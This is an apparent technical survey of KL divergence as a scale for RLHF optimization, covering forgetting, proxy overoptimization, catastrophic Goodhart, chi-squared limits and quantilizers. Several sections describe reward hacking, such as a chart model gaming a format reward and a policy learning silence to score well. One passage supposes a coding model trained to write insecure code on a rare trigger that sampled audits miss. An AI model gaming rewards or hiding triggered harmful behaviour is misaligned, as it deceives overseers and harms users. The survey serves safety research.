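Part of the difference comes from how divergence builds up. Best-of-*n* searches close to the starting policy, and each doubling of *n* adds at most one bit. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from where the last one ended. For small changes, divergence behaves like a squared distance, so it grows with the square of the number of steps taken in a consistent direction. Gao and colleagues observed roughly this pattern when they trained without a KL penalty. If one step moves the policy by 0.01 nats, ten steps in the same direction move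 it by about 1 nat and a hundred by about 100. Best-of-*n* would need about 10<sup>44</sup> draws per prompt to reach 100 nats.

Some of the divergence may also be unrelated to the reward. Suppose replies vary in two independent features, helpfulness and formality, which both follow bell curves, and the reward depends only on helpfulness. Raising a feature's average by *s* standard deviations adds *s*²/2 nats of divergence. A policy that raises helpfulness by two standard deviations has a divergence of 2 nats. If training also raises formality by four, the divergence is 10 nats and the reward is the same. Gao and colleagues point out that such changes are possible, but this doesn't establish how much of PPO's divergence they explain.

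Best-of-*n* wastes little divergence in this way, because it picks replies only by their reward. If rewards follow a bell curve, its divergence is close to the least that any policy would need for the same improvement:

| *n* | Improvement in standard deviations | Divergence of best-of-*n* | Least divergence for that improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.65 bits | 2.25 bits |
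| 100 | 2.51 | 5.22 bits | 4.54 bits |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8.52 bits | 7.58 bits |

Best-of-*n* does even better on win rate, the chance that the selected reply outranks an ordinary one. The best of 16 wins 94.12% of the time, and no policy with the same divergence can win more than 94.13%. Beirami and colleagues also found best-of-*n* close to optimal on win rate in their examples. According to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025), earlier experiments often found that best-of-*n* had a higher win rate than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty at a given divergence.

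When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against proxy reward instead of divergence, best-of-*n* and PPO looked more alike but still differed. PPO initially needed a larger gain in proxy reward to match the true reward of best-of-*n*, but its true reward later reached a higher peak.

### Loss of earlier skills as a common scale

Changes that are irrelevant to the reward can still damage a model, so total divergence could be a fair scale for measuring how much a model has forgotten, even across methods that use it very differently.

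In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of combinations of training settings. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They tested each trained model on six unrelated benchmarks, covering skills such as coding and common sense. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

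Language models are too expensive to train thousands of times, so the researchers also built a toy version, a small network that learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at labeling clothing. During this further training, any even answer counted as correct for an even digit and any odd answer for an odd digit, so many different policies could score perfectly, as with most language tasks.

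With about 500 runs per method, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL divergence on the new task, regardless of which method produced the model. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation. For the language models, it explained 71%, and the researchers attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of accuracy and divergence.

If divergence determines forgetting, supervised training should cause very little forgetting when its labels minimize divergence. In the toy task, the researchers could compute those labels exactly. Suppose the original network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 18% for some image, and each odd digit 2%. Labeling every even image "0" is perfectly accurate, but a policy that follows these labels diverges from the original by 2.47 bits. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over the five even digits is just as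 accurate and diverges by only 0.15 bits. Networks trained on minimum-divergence labels forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. In another test, supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model reproduced that model's balance of learning and forgetting. Both results suggest that the final policy matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

Other measures predicted forgetting less well in the toy task. Several measures of how far the network's parameters had moved explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, and changes in its internal activations explained about half. KL divergence with the policy first in the formula, instead of the original model, did nearly as well, explaining 93%.

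Shenfeld and colleagues also tested why reinforcement learning diverges less than supervised training. Of four algorithms, the two that trained on the model's own current outputs reached the same accuracy with less divergence, including one that learned only from correct answers. Training on a model's own outputs mostly shifts probability among answers it already gives, whereas outside examples can pull it toward answers it would rarely have written. For the same improvement, reinforcement learning therefore seems to require more divergence than best-of-*n* but less than supervised fine-tuning.

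Two other papers support parts of these findings. In *GFT* (2026), supervised training on math produced the largest divergence and the most forgetting, while the model trained with GRPO stayed close to the original and kept most of its skills. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned a Mistral model in 48 ways. Most versions had a KL divergence between 0.02 and 0.3 per token, and above 0.3 the model's helpfulness score fell sharply.

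### Where divergence fails to predict forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training, but the link to divergence was weaker. They trained two small models with three methods on three tasks. Over the 18 results, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Using the logarithm of the divergence raises this only to 0.62, so a few extreme values don't explain the weak link. Similar divergences could come with very different amounts of forgetting:

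| Model and new task | Training method | Divergence | Average drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 points |
| Llama 1B, following instructions | Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | Supervised, on its own earlier answers | 3.0 | 14.0 points |

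For each model and task, GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop. Between the two supervised methods, however, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of six cases.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a similar problem when it compared six training methods, none of them reinforcement learning, on two models. When the models learned from invented news articles, divergence correlated positively with forgetting, at 0.22 to 0.54. When they learned from biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative. Each correlation rests on only six points, so each is weak evidence alone. Still, the two studies together suggest that divergence separates reinforcement learning from supervised training better than it ranks supervised methods.

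Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found an exception to that separation in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as Shenfeld and colleagues, also on science questions. Their reinforcement-learning model diverged further from the original than their supervised model did, yet kept more of its earlier skills. Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues, they started reinforcement learning from the supervised model and measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one, and these differences may matter. They suggest that forgetting depends on how much of the original model's internal machinery survives training, which the model's outputs may not reveal.

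The size of the change to the parameters is another possible predictor of forgetting, besides divergence. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the parameters and move toward those that score well. The two methods performed about equally well on most new tasks. But in a test of common-sense reasoning, accuracy under evolution strategies fell about 10% below its best level, while accuracy under GRPO stayed stable. Evolution strategies had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had, which Abdi and colleagues consider the cause of the forgetting. Parameter movement may matter when it is this large, even though it predicted forgetting poorly in the toy task.

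### Changing weights, selecting replies and rewriting prompts

Developers can also optimize a system by rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares this with training the model's weights and selecting among its outputs. The paper contains mathematics and constructed examples but no new experiments on language models. It describes an earlier case in which a rewritten prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favored, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

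One of Wahi's examples shows that a policy with a small divergence from the starting distribution can exploit a proxy more than a policy with a large one. Three outputs start out equally likely and are all worthless, but the proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1, so it overestimates the average quality by 0.33. A policy that gives the first output a probability of 70% and splits the rest equally has a divergence of 0.40 bits and reduces the overestimate to 0.15. Another policy, which raises only the second output's probability, to 40%, has a divergence of 0.02 bits and increases the overestimate to 0.40.

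A larger example has five outputs and two flawed proxies. One proxy overrates outputs that are rare and poor, and the other overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Wahi represents prompt editing by a simple rule that can shift probability in only one direction or its opposite, up to a limit. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. The divergences in the table follow from the probabilities that Wahi specifies:

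| What the proxy overrates | Method | Divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, poor outputs | Best of 8 | 1.60 bits | 0.68 |
| Rare, poor outputs | Prompt editing | 1.76 bits | 0.60 |
| Rare, poor outputs | Best of 4,096 | 7.64 bits | 0.10 |
| The most common output | Prompt editing | 0.63 bits | 0.04 |
| The most common output | Best of 8 | 0.97 bits | 0.003 |

Optimizing the second proxy destroys nearly all the value with less than one bit of divergence, whereas optimizing the first doubles the value with nearly twice as much divergence. The location of the proxy's errors matters more here than the divergence or the method.

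Divergence does set one limit that applies equally to all three methods. If the proxy's errors lie within a range of width *M*, a policy with a divergence of *D* nats can change the average error by at most

$$M\sqrt{D/2}.$$

Above 2 nats, this limit exceeds *M*, the most the average error could change. It can therefore reassure a developer about a very small change, but it is uninformative for the larger divergences common in training.

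Total divergence is harder to measure when methods are combined. If a developer rewrites the prompt and then keeps the best of 16 replies, the best-of-*n* formula gives the divergence from the model with the new prompt, not the old one. Adding the divergence caused by the prompt change doesn't give the total, for the same reason that divergences don't add up across training stages. The length of the edit isn't a reliable measure either, since one added line can change behavior more than a page of examples.

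### Proxy gain and least divergence as alternatives

Since Gao and colleagues found better agreement between methods on proxy reward, developers could compare methods by how much each one raised it. This only works if the methods use the same proxy, because most reward models have an arbitrary zero and scale. A large gain in proxy reward may also bring little improvement on the actual task. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that answered questions about charts was rewarded only for using the right format. Its reward rose to 4.7 times its starting value, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Each unit of reward gained brought 0.17 units of accuracy, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 when the reward depended on the answer.

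The least-divergence measure, which counts only the divergence that a result required, removes both the arbitrary scale and the wasted changes. It is simple to calculate for tasks with a pass/fail result. If the reference passes with probability *w* and the policy passes with a higher probability *p*, the least divergence is

$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{w} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-w}.$$

The least-divergence policy keeps the original proportions among passing replies and among failing replies, and changes only the total probability of each group. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for the case in which every reply passes. They also show that reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward converges on the least-divergence policy under idealized conditions, which neural networks don't generally meet.

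Raising a pass rate from 20% to 80% takes at least 1.2 bits of optimization, while raising it from 50% to 80% takes at least 0.28 bits. The calculation needs only pass rates, so it works for any training method, for edited prompts and for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. An evaluator can also count independently checked successes instead of using the proxy reward, which would give a low figure for the format-trained chart model. If pass rates vary between prompts, a figure based on the overall averages may be too low but is never too high.

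The main difficulty is measuring rare successes. If the reference passes one time in 1,000, reaching a 50% pass rate takes at least 4.0 bits. If it passes one time in 10,000, it takes at least 5.6 bits. An evaluator who sees no successes in 1,000 attempts can't tell which case applies. The measure also omits side effects by design, so it is the wrong one for predicting forgetting.

### Different tokenizers and starting points

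Model families split text into tokens differently, but each trained model usually has the same tokenizer as its own reference, so evaluators can still calculate the divergence per reply. Only averages per token need converting, as with pretraining losses.

Comparing one model family with another is harder. *Byte Language Models* (2026) proves that a complete text contains the same total information under any reversible tokenizer, so evaluators can compare the probabilities that two models give to whole texts. But several token sequences may produce the same text, and the text's exact probability under a model is the sum of the probabilities of all those sequences. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) shows how to convert a model's probabilities from one vocabulary to another through bytes. The full conversion can take a lot of computation.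 *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) notes that one straightforward version needs 30,000 to 250,000 probabilities for every token. Approximations that take less computation introduce errors that compound.

Researchers therefore often divide by the length of the text in bytes. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gives the example of a 1,000-nat divergence over texts averaging 972 bytes, which is 1.03 nats, or 1.48 bits, per byte. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) cites a warning that dividing by bytes only partly corrects for differences in vocabulary.

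Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, used bits per byte to compare many kinds of change on one set of 10,000 texts:

| Models compared | Median divergence per byte |
|---|---|
| Before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 bits |
| Before and after rounding the parameters to 8 bits | 0.44 bits |
| Random pairs of the same model type | 0.95 bits |
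| Random pairs across all model types | 2.2 bits |

Rounding is meant to save memory rather than to steer the model's behavior, yet it changed the typical model's output probabilities about as much as fine-tuning did. The two rows cover different sets of models, so the small difference between them means little. The figures are also approximations based on the variance of log ratios on fixed texts, and they are less reliable for models that are far apart. Still, they show that expressing divergence in a common unit doesn't make it a measure of optimization.

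Even models with the same tokenizer are hard to compare if they start from different points. A model that already passes 50% of its tests needs much less change to reach 80% than one that passes 20%. Training steps aren't a common scale either. Gao and colleagues tested two policies, and after the same number of steps the larger one had diverged less from its starting point than the smaller one.

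### Comparisons that hold up

Plain divergence is most useful for comparing checkpoints from one training run, provided the reference, prompts and sampling settings stay the same. A checkpoint at 20 nats has moved further from the reference than one at 10, and an overoptimization curve fitted to that method and proxy can show how the extra movement affected true reward.

Among models fine-tuned from the same starting point on the same task, a much larger divergence is a reasonable warning of more forgetting. Small differences shouldn't decide which model to keep, especially between two supervised methods, because testing the old skills directly is more reliable.

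When two methods optimize the same proxy from the same reference, evaluators can compare their whole curves of true reward against divergence. If one method gains 0.8 in true reward at 5 nats and the other gains 0.5, the first uses divergence more efficiently on that task, but the equal divergence doesn't mean the two policies have been optimized equally. For best-of-*n*, evaluators should use the true divergence where possible, since the standard formula can overstate it.

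The clearest way to compare model families is by the minimum divergence calculated from pass rates on shared tasks, regardless of which tokenizers the models use or how developers trained them.

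## Looking for harmful changes behind a small divergence

A policy's KL divergence from its reference is an average over prompts and replies, so it can stay small even if training has changed the policy's behavior in an important way on a few prompts. Suppose training has taught a coding model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions one particular company. If one prompt in 10,000 mentions the company, and the policy diverges by 30 nats on those prompts and not at all on the rest, the average is 0.003 nats. An evaluator who measures the divergence on 1,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of including none that mention the company.

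### How far a rare event can grow

A harmful reply may also be possible on every prompt but very unlikely. To see how likely training can make it under a given KL limit, apply the least-divergence formula for pass rates to harmful replies instead of passing ones. If *w* is the probability of a harmful reply under the reference and *p* is its probability under the policy, then

$$p \ln \frac{p}{w} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-w} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

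If the reference model gives a harmful reply one time in a million, a policy with a KL limit of one nat can give one 9.5% of the time. Harmful replies add 0.095 × ln 95,000, or 1.09 nats, to the divergence, and the other replies subtract 0.09. The 95,000-fold increase adds so little because the formula multiplies its logarithm by the small share of replies that are harmful.

| KL limit | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million event | Highest probability of a one-in-a-billion event |
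|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 nats | 41% | 27% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

If the KL limit is 13.8 nats, a one-in-a-million event can become certain. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) gives the general rule that a KL limit no longer restricts an event's probability once the limit reaches minus the natural log of the event's reference probability.

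Smaller increases can still matter in a widely used system. Raising an event's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand requires a divergence of only 0.013 nats. In a service that writes a million replies a day, the event would go from about once in three years to 1,000 times a day. An evaluator who samples 500 replies has a 61% chance of seeing none of these events. The k1 estimator would then give a divergence of about −0.001 nats, which is easy to mistake for no change.

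Limiting the log likelihood ratio of every reply is much stricter than limiting the average. If no reply's log likelihood ratio exceeds one nat, no reply or group of replies can become more than *e* times as likely. A one-in-a-million event then stays below three in a million.

Best-of-*n* has a limit of this kind built in, since it can't make any reply more than *n* times as likely. If the original model gives a harmful reply once in a million times, the best of 16 gives it at most 16 times in a million, however much the proxy reward favors it. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence from the original model of at most 1.84 nats, but a policy trained to the same divergence could give the harmful reply 16.5% of the time.

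### Catastrophic Goodhart

If the proxy reward overrates a rare reply, training can raise the proxy reward by making that reply common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines when a KL penalty keeps the error under control. The answer depends on the error's tail, which is how quickly the probability of very large errors falls as their size increases.

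A quantity *X* has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{sx} \Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

Human height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Wealth and financial returns have heavy tails, so a single extreme case can dominate the total.

When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, a policy can earn as much of it as it likes with almost no divergence. Choose a high threshold *t* and make rewards above *t* occur with probability *c*/*t*, leaving everything else in its original proportions. These rewards are all larger than *t*, so they add at least *c* to the average. The divergence is at most about

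$$\frac{c}{t} \, \ln \frac{1}{\Pr(X > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so raising the threshold shrinks the divergence toward zero without reducing the gain. Suppose, for example, that the reference exceeds a reward of *x* with probability 1/*x*³, for *x* above 1, and that *c* is 10:

| Threshold | Reference exceeds it | Policy exceeds it | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
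|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 14.9 | 1.06 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15.0 | 0.15 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15.0 | 0.02 nats |

A larger *c* would give a larger gain, and a higher threshold would bring the divergence back down. The usual training objective, average reward minus a KL penalty, therefore has no maximum, however strong the penalty. With lighter tails, the same gain of 15 requires a divergence of at least 12.2 nats if the reward follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and at least 112.5 nats if it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

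The policy in the last row behaves just like the reference 99.9% of the time. If the true reward has a light tail, such a small divergence can hardly change its average, for the same reason that Mroueh's square-root ceiling holds. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the true reward fails to improve, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. However, if the true reward has a heavy tail of very bad outcomes, the same construction can lower its average without limit.

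Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of the true reward. Training with a KL penalty aims at the reference multiplied by an exponential of the proxy reward. If the true reward is *v* and the error is *x*, that exponential splits into two factors:

$$Q(v)\,Q(x)\,e^{\lambda(v+x)} = Q(v)\,e^{\lambda v} \cdot Q(x)\,e^{\lambda x}.$$

The policy's distribution of true reward is therefore the same as if the proxy had no error. Some of the divergence goes into raising the error, but a weaker penalty (a larger λ) still raises the true reward. With a heavy tail this argument fails, because the second factor adds up to infinity and can't be turned into probabilities.

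Independence is essential, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a bell curve, and the proxy has a large random error for outputs within one standard deviation of the average but none for the others. The highest proxy scores then nearly all come from ordinary outputs with lucky errors. However strict the selection, the average true reward never gets much above one standard deviation. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but working through the example gives one.)

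Kwa and colleagues also considered a policy with no KL penalty that selects only outputs scoring above a threshold on the proxy. If the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, all the benefit again disappears as the threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the error's tail determines whether too much optimization is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and still finds a harmful case with heavy-tailed errors.

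### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards for the Llama texts looked roughly like a bell curve, as did the smaller model's rewards for random tokens. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous.

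Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the researchers also used an optimization method to search for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. But Llama would almost never write it, as its log probability was −1,340 nats. A policy that used this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a divergence of

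$$0.01 \times (1{,}339.7 + \ln 0.01) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

and would gain only 0.026 in average reward. Selecting the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own outputs has the same divergence and would gain far more. For this reward model, the adversarial text was too improbable and its reward too small to cause catastrophic Goodhart.

These tests are reassuring but limited. They measured the tail of the reward, while the theory concerns the tail of the error. A light-tailed reward with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual, though. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10<sup>2,000</sup> possible sequences. Error and true reward also probably aren't independent in practice. Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely explanation.

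Training may also never find the policies that the theorem describes. Kwa and colleagues think divergence and proxy reward would more likely grow together, which might still improve the true reward. But they expect little improvement in the true reward if developers hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary replies.

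Reinforcement learning usually has to sample a reply before reinforcing it, and a reply with an enormous reward would stand out in the training logs. Developers who look for outliers should therefore catch many of these failures. This check would not help with a model that worked out what the reward function favors and acted on it without ever receiving the reward in training.

### Bounded rewards

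The simplest way to avoid catastrophic Goodhart is to bound the reward. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy that diverges by *D* nats can gain at most √(*D*/2), so the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that bounds the reward by replacing the raw score with the estimated probability that people would prefer the reply to a reference reply. The paper attributes the method's stable training to the bounded reward.

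The bound has to apply to each reply's reward. If developers bound only the average reward, one very large reward can still dominate it. Bounding can also remove information that matters. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would stop distinguishing large losses from ruinous ones if developers clipped its rewards.

Even a bounded reward can make a rare harmful reply common. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, studied a simple model in which an AI judge overrates a few rare bad outputs. Suppose the reference writes a bad reply one time in 1,000. The true reward is −1 for bad replies and 0 for good ones, but the judge gives 1 to the bad replies and 0 to the good ones. On the reference's own outputs the judge looks excellent, with an average squared error of 0.004. Training with a KL penalty gives these results:

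| Penalty strength β | Share of bad replies | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.51 nats |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.4 nats |

Having people label more of the reference's outputs is an inefficient way to fix the judge, because so few of them are bad. In the model, the number of labels required grows in proportion to the rarity of the bad outputs. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose labeling outputs from a different distribution, which gives extra weight to outputs that optimization might make common. In experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, while labels from the original model's outputs did not.

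### When the reference is itself a learned predictor

A KL limit can only be as protective as its reference. The reference is usually a model trained to predict what people write, though developers often treat it as a stand-in for trustworthy human behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that using a predictive model as the reference makes the protection much weaker.

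Part of the problem is that a policy can diverge greatly from a trusted person even when both have a small divergence from a model of that person. Suppose the person never takes a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because the training data can't rule it out. The person's divergence from the model is only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person.

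Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the human behavior seen so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. One such program behaves like a human. A slightly longer one behaves like a human until some unprecedented event, and then maximizes reward. Both fit the data equally well, so the data can't rule out the second. If its extra instructions take 40 bits to write, it starts with at least 2<sup>−40</sup> times the weight of the first. When the event occurs, a policy can switch to maximizing reward from then on, with a total divergence from the predictor of roughly 40 bits.

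More human data helps little, because something simple and unprecedented can always happen later. As the data grows, the length of the shortest description of such an event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, so the safe KL limit barely rises.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real model, Mixtral 8x7B. One copy played a student, and they used reinforcement learning to train a policy to play the teacher. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, and the policy had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

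The policies learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which even the original model was likely to stay silent. GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's transcripts to those of the 10-nat policy in 85% of comparisons, and to those of the 20-nat policy in 89%.

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence. If they are right, the policy was further from human behavior than from the model of human behavior. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the average divergence per token was lower, but silence was just as common with 10 nats and more common with 20. They therefore recommend that developers track total divergence rather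 than the average per token.

The experiment shows that a policy can switch a predictor into a simple, un-humanlike pattern with little divergence. It doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviors are generally simple, which the argument also needs, and the theorem concerns a predictor that no computer could run.

Cohen and colleagues also propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person gives it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the system asks a human for help with the remaining probability. If one of the models is correct, a policy's KL divergence from this reference is at least as large as its divergence from the trusted person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to build a good approximation of this reference for large language models.

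### Chi-squared divergence and the largest likelihood ratio

A better reference doesn't change how much a KL limit lets rare events grow. For that, developers can use a measure that gives more weight to large likelihood ratios. The Rényi divergences are a family of such measures, with a number α, the order, that sets how much weight large ratios receive:

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}\right]$$

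As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the policy's average likelihood ratio minus one. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the log of the largest likelihood ratio. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) explains that KL gives tight bounds for ordinary probabilities, while Rényi divergence is suited to rare events. A limit of one nat has very different effects under the three measures:

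| Measure limited to one nat | One-in-a-million event can reach | One-in-a-billion event can reach |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 0.13% | 0.004% |
| Log of the largest likelihood ratio | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a billion |

Some alternatives to KL are weaker constraints. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, so a limit of 0.1 lets a one-in-a-million event rise to 10%. Cohen and colleagues prove that optimizing a policy under such a limit makes only reward-maximizing actions more likely, which is dangerous if those actions are harmful.

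Chi-squared divergence also limits how much worse a proxy can get. If σ is the standard deviation of the proxy's error on the reference's outputs, then the average error changes by at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{\chi^2}$$

when the policy replaces the reference. In the example of the flawed judge, σ is 0.063. At a KL divergence of 0.51 nats, χ² is already 16.5, so the formula allows the average error to grow by 0.26, which is exactly what happens. The same inequality limits the proxy reward itself, provided its variance is finite. In the earlier table of heavy-tailed rewards, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.02 nats as the threshold rises, while χ² increases from about 10,000 to about a million.

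*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a training method by adding a chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimization. If rewards span a range *R*, a KL penalty lets a reply become up to about *e*<sup>*R*/β</sup> times as likely, while the combined KL and chi-squared penalty allows only about 1 + *R*/β times. When *R*/β is 10, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. In the judge example, the combined penalty would hold bad replies to 0.9% at the setting where a KL penalty alone let them reach 96%.

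The stricter limit on χ² applies equally to good replies. Suppose a model solves a hard problem one time in 1,000, and training could raise this to 50%. The KL divergence would be 2.8 nats, but χ² would be 249. Keeping χ² below 20 would limit the success rate to about 14%. Chi-squared penalties therefore make more sense with an unreliable reward model than with an exact checker.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that Rényi limits keep the proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards where KL limits can fail. In tests with both artificially heavy-tailed rewards and token sequences designed to fool a reward model, higher-order Rényi penalties produced fewer extreme rewards than KL and kept the proxy closer to the true reward. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues,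 2026) shows theoretically that training with fresh feedback can remain efficient under many penalties, including a mixture of KL and chi-squared.

These measures are more useful for constraining training than for finding harm afterward. When training raises an event's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, χ² is about 1,000 and the KL divergence is 0.013 nats. But most samples of 500 replies don't contain the event, and an evaluator with such a sample would estimate both at almost zero. For long replies, χ² is also very hard to estimate because a few replies with huge likelihood ratios dominate the average. Any policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats has a χ² of at least 22,000. The largest likelihood ratio is harder still to estimate, because the reply that has it may not appear in the sample.

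### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the reference's outputs, never makes an output more than 1/*q* times as likely, so nobody has to estimate the largest likelihood ratio. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). It was meant for goals that leave out something important, such as a goal of making money on the stock market that doesn't include avoiding causing a crash.

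*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee. If the proxy ignores some harm that averages *k* under the reference, that harm averages at most *k*/*q* under a quantilizer that picks from the top fraction *q* of the reference. For example, if human traders cause an average of $10 of hidden damage per trade, a system that picks from the top 1% of their trades causes an average of at most $1,000 per trade. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee when the proxy can only overestimate performance. If the proxy can also underestimate performance without limit, only copying the reference exactly has any guarantee.

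Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. On all three, the quantilizers earned more of the true reward than agents trained to maximize the misleading one. But they clearly beat simple imitation of the human examples only on the hopping task, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These quantilizers only approximated the ideal design because they were trained on a limited number of examples.

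*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is safe even if nobody knows which apple is rotten. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from, the same problem that Cohen and colleagues raise about learned references. Another drawback of quantilizing is lower performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that limiting optimization restricts a system's abilities so broadly that it is unlikely to be a worthwhile safeguard. A smaller *q* recovers some performance, but when *q* is one in a million, hidden harms can grow a millionfold.

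### Divergence over visited states

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in each action can add up to a very different result. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a system that controls insulin for simulated diabetes patients and has a proxy reward that emphasizes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in its individual actions, but its patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

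They therefore compare how often the two policies visit each state, such as each glucose level, and limit the chi-squared divergence between these frequencies. They also prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves over the reference. This bound depends on the correlation between proxy and true reward in the states the reference visits. They show that limits on individual actions generally can't provide such a guarantee.

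The next table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and scores aren't comparable between rows:

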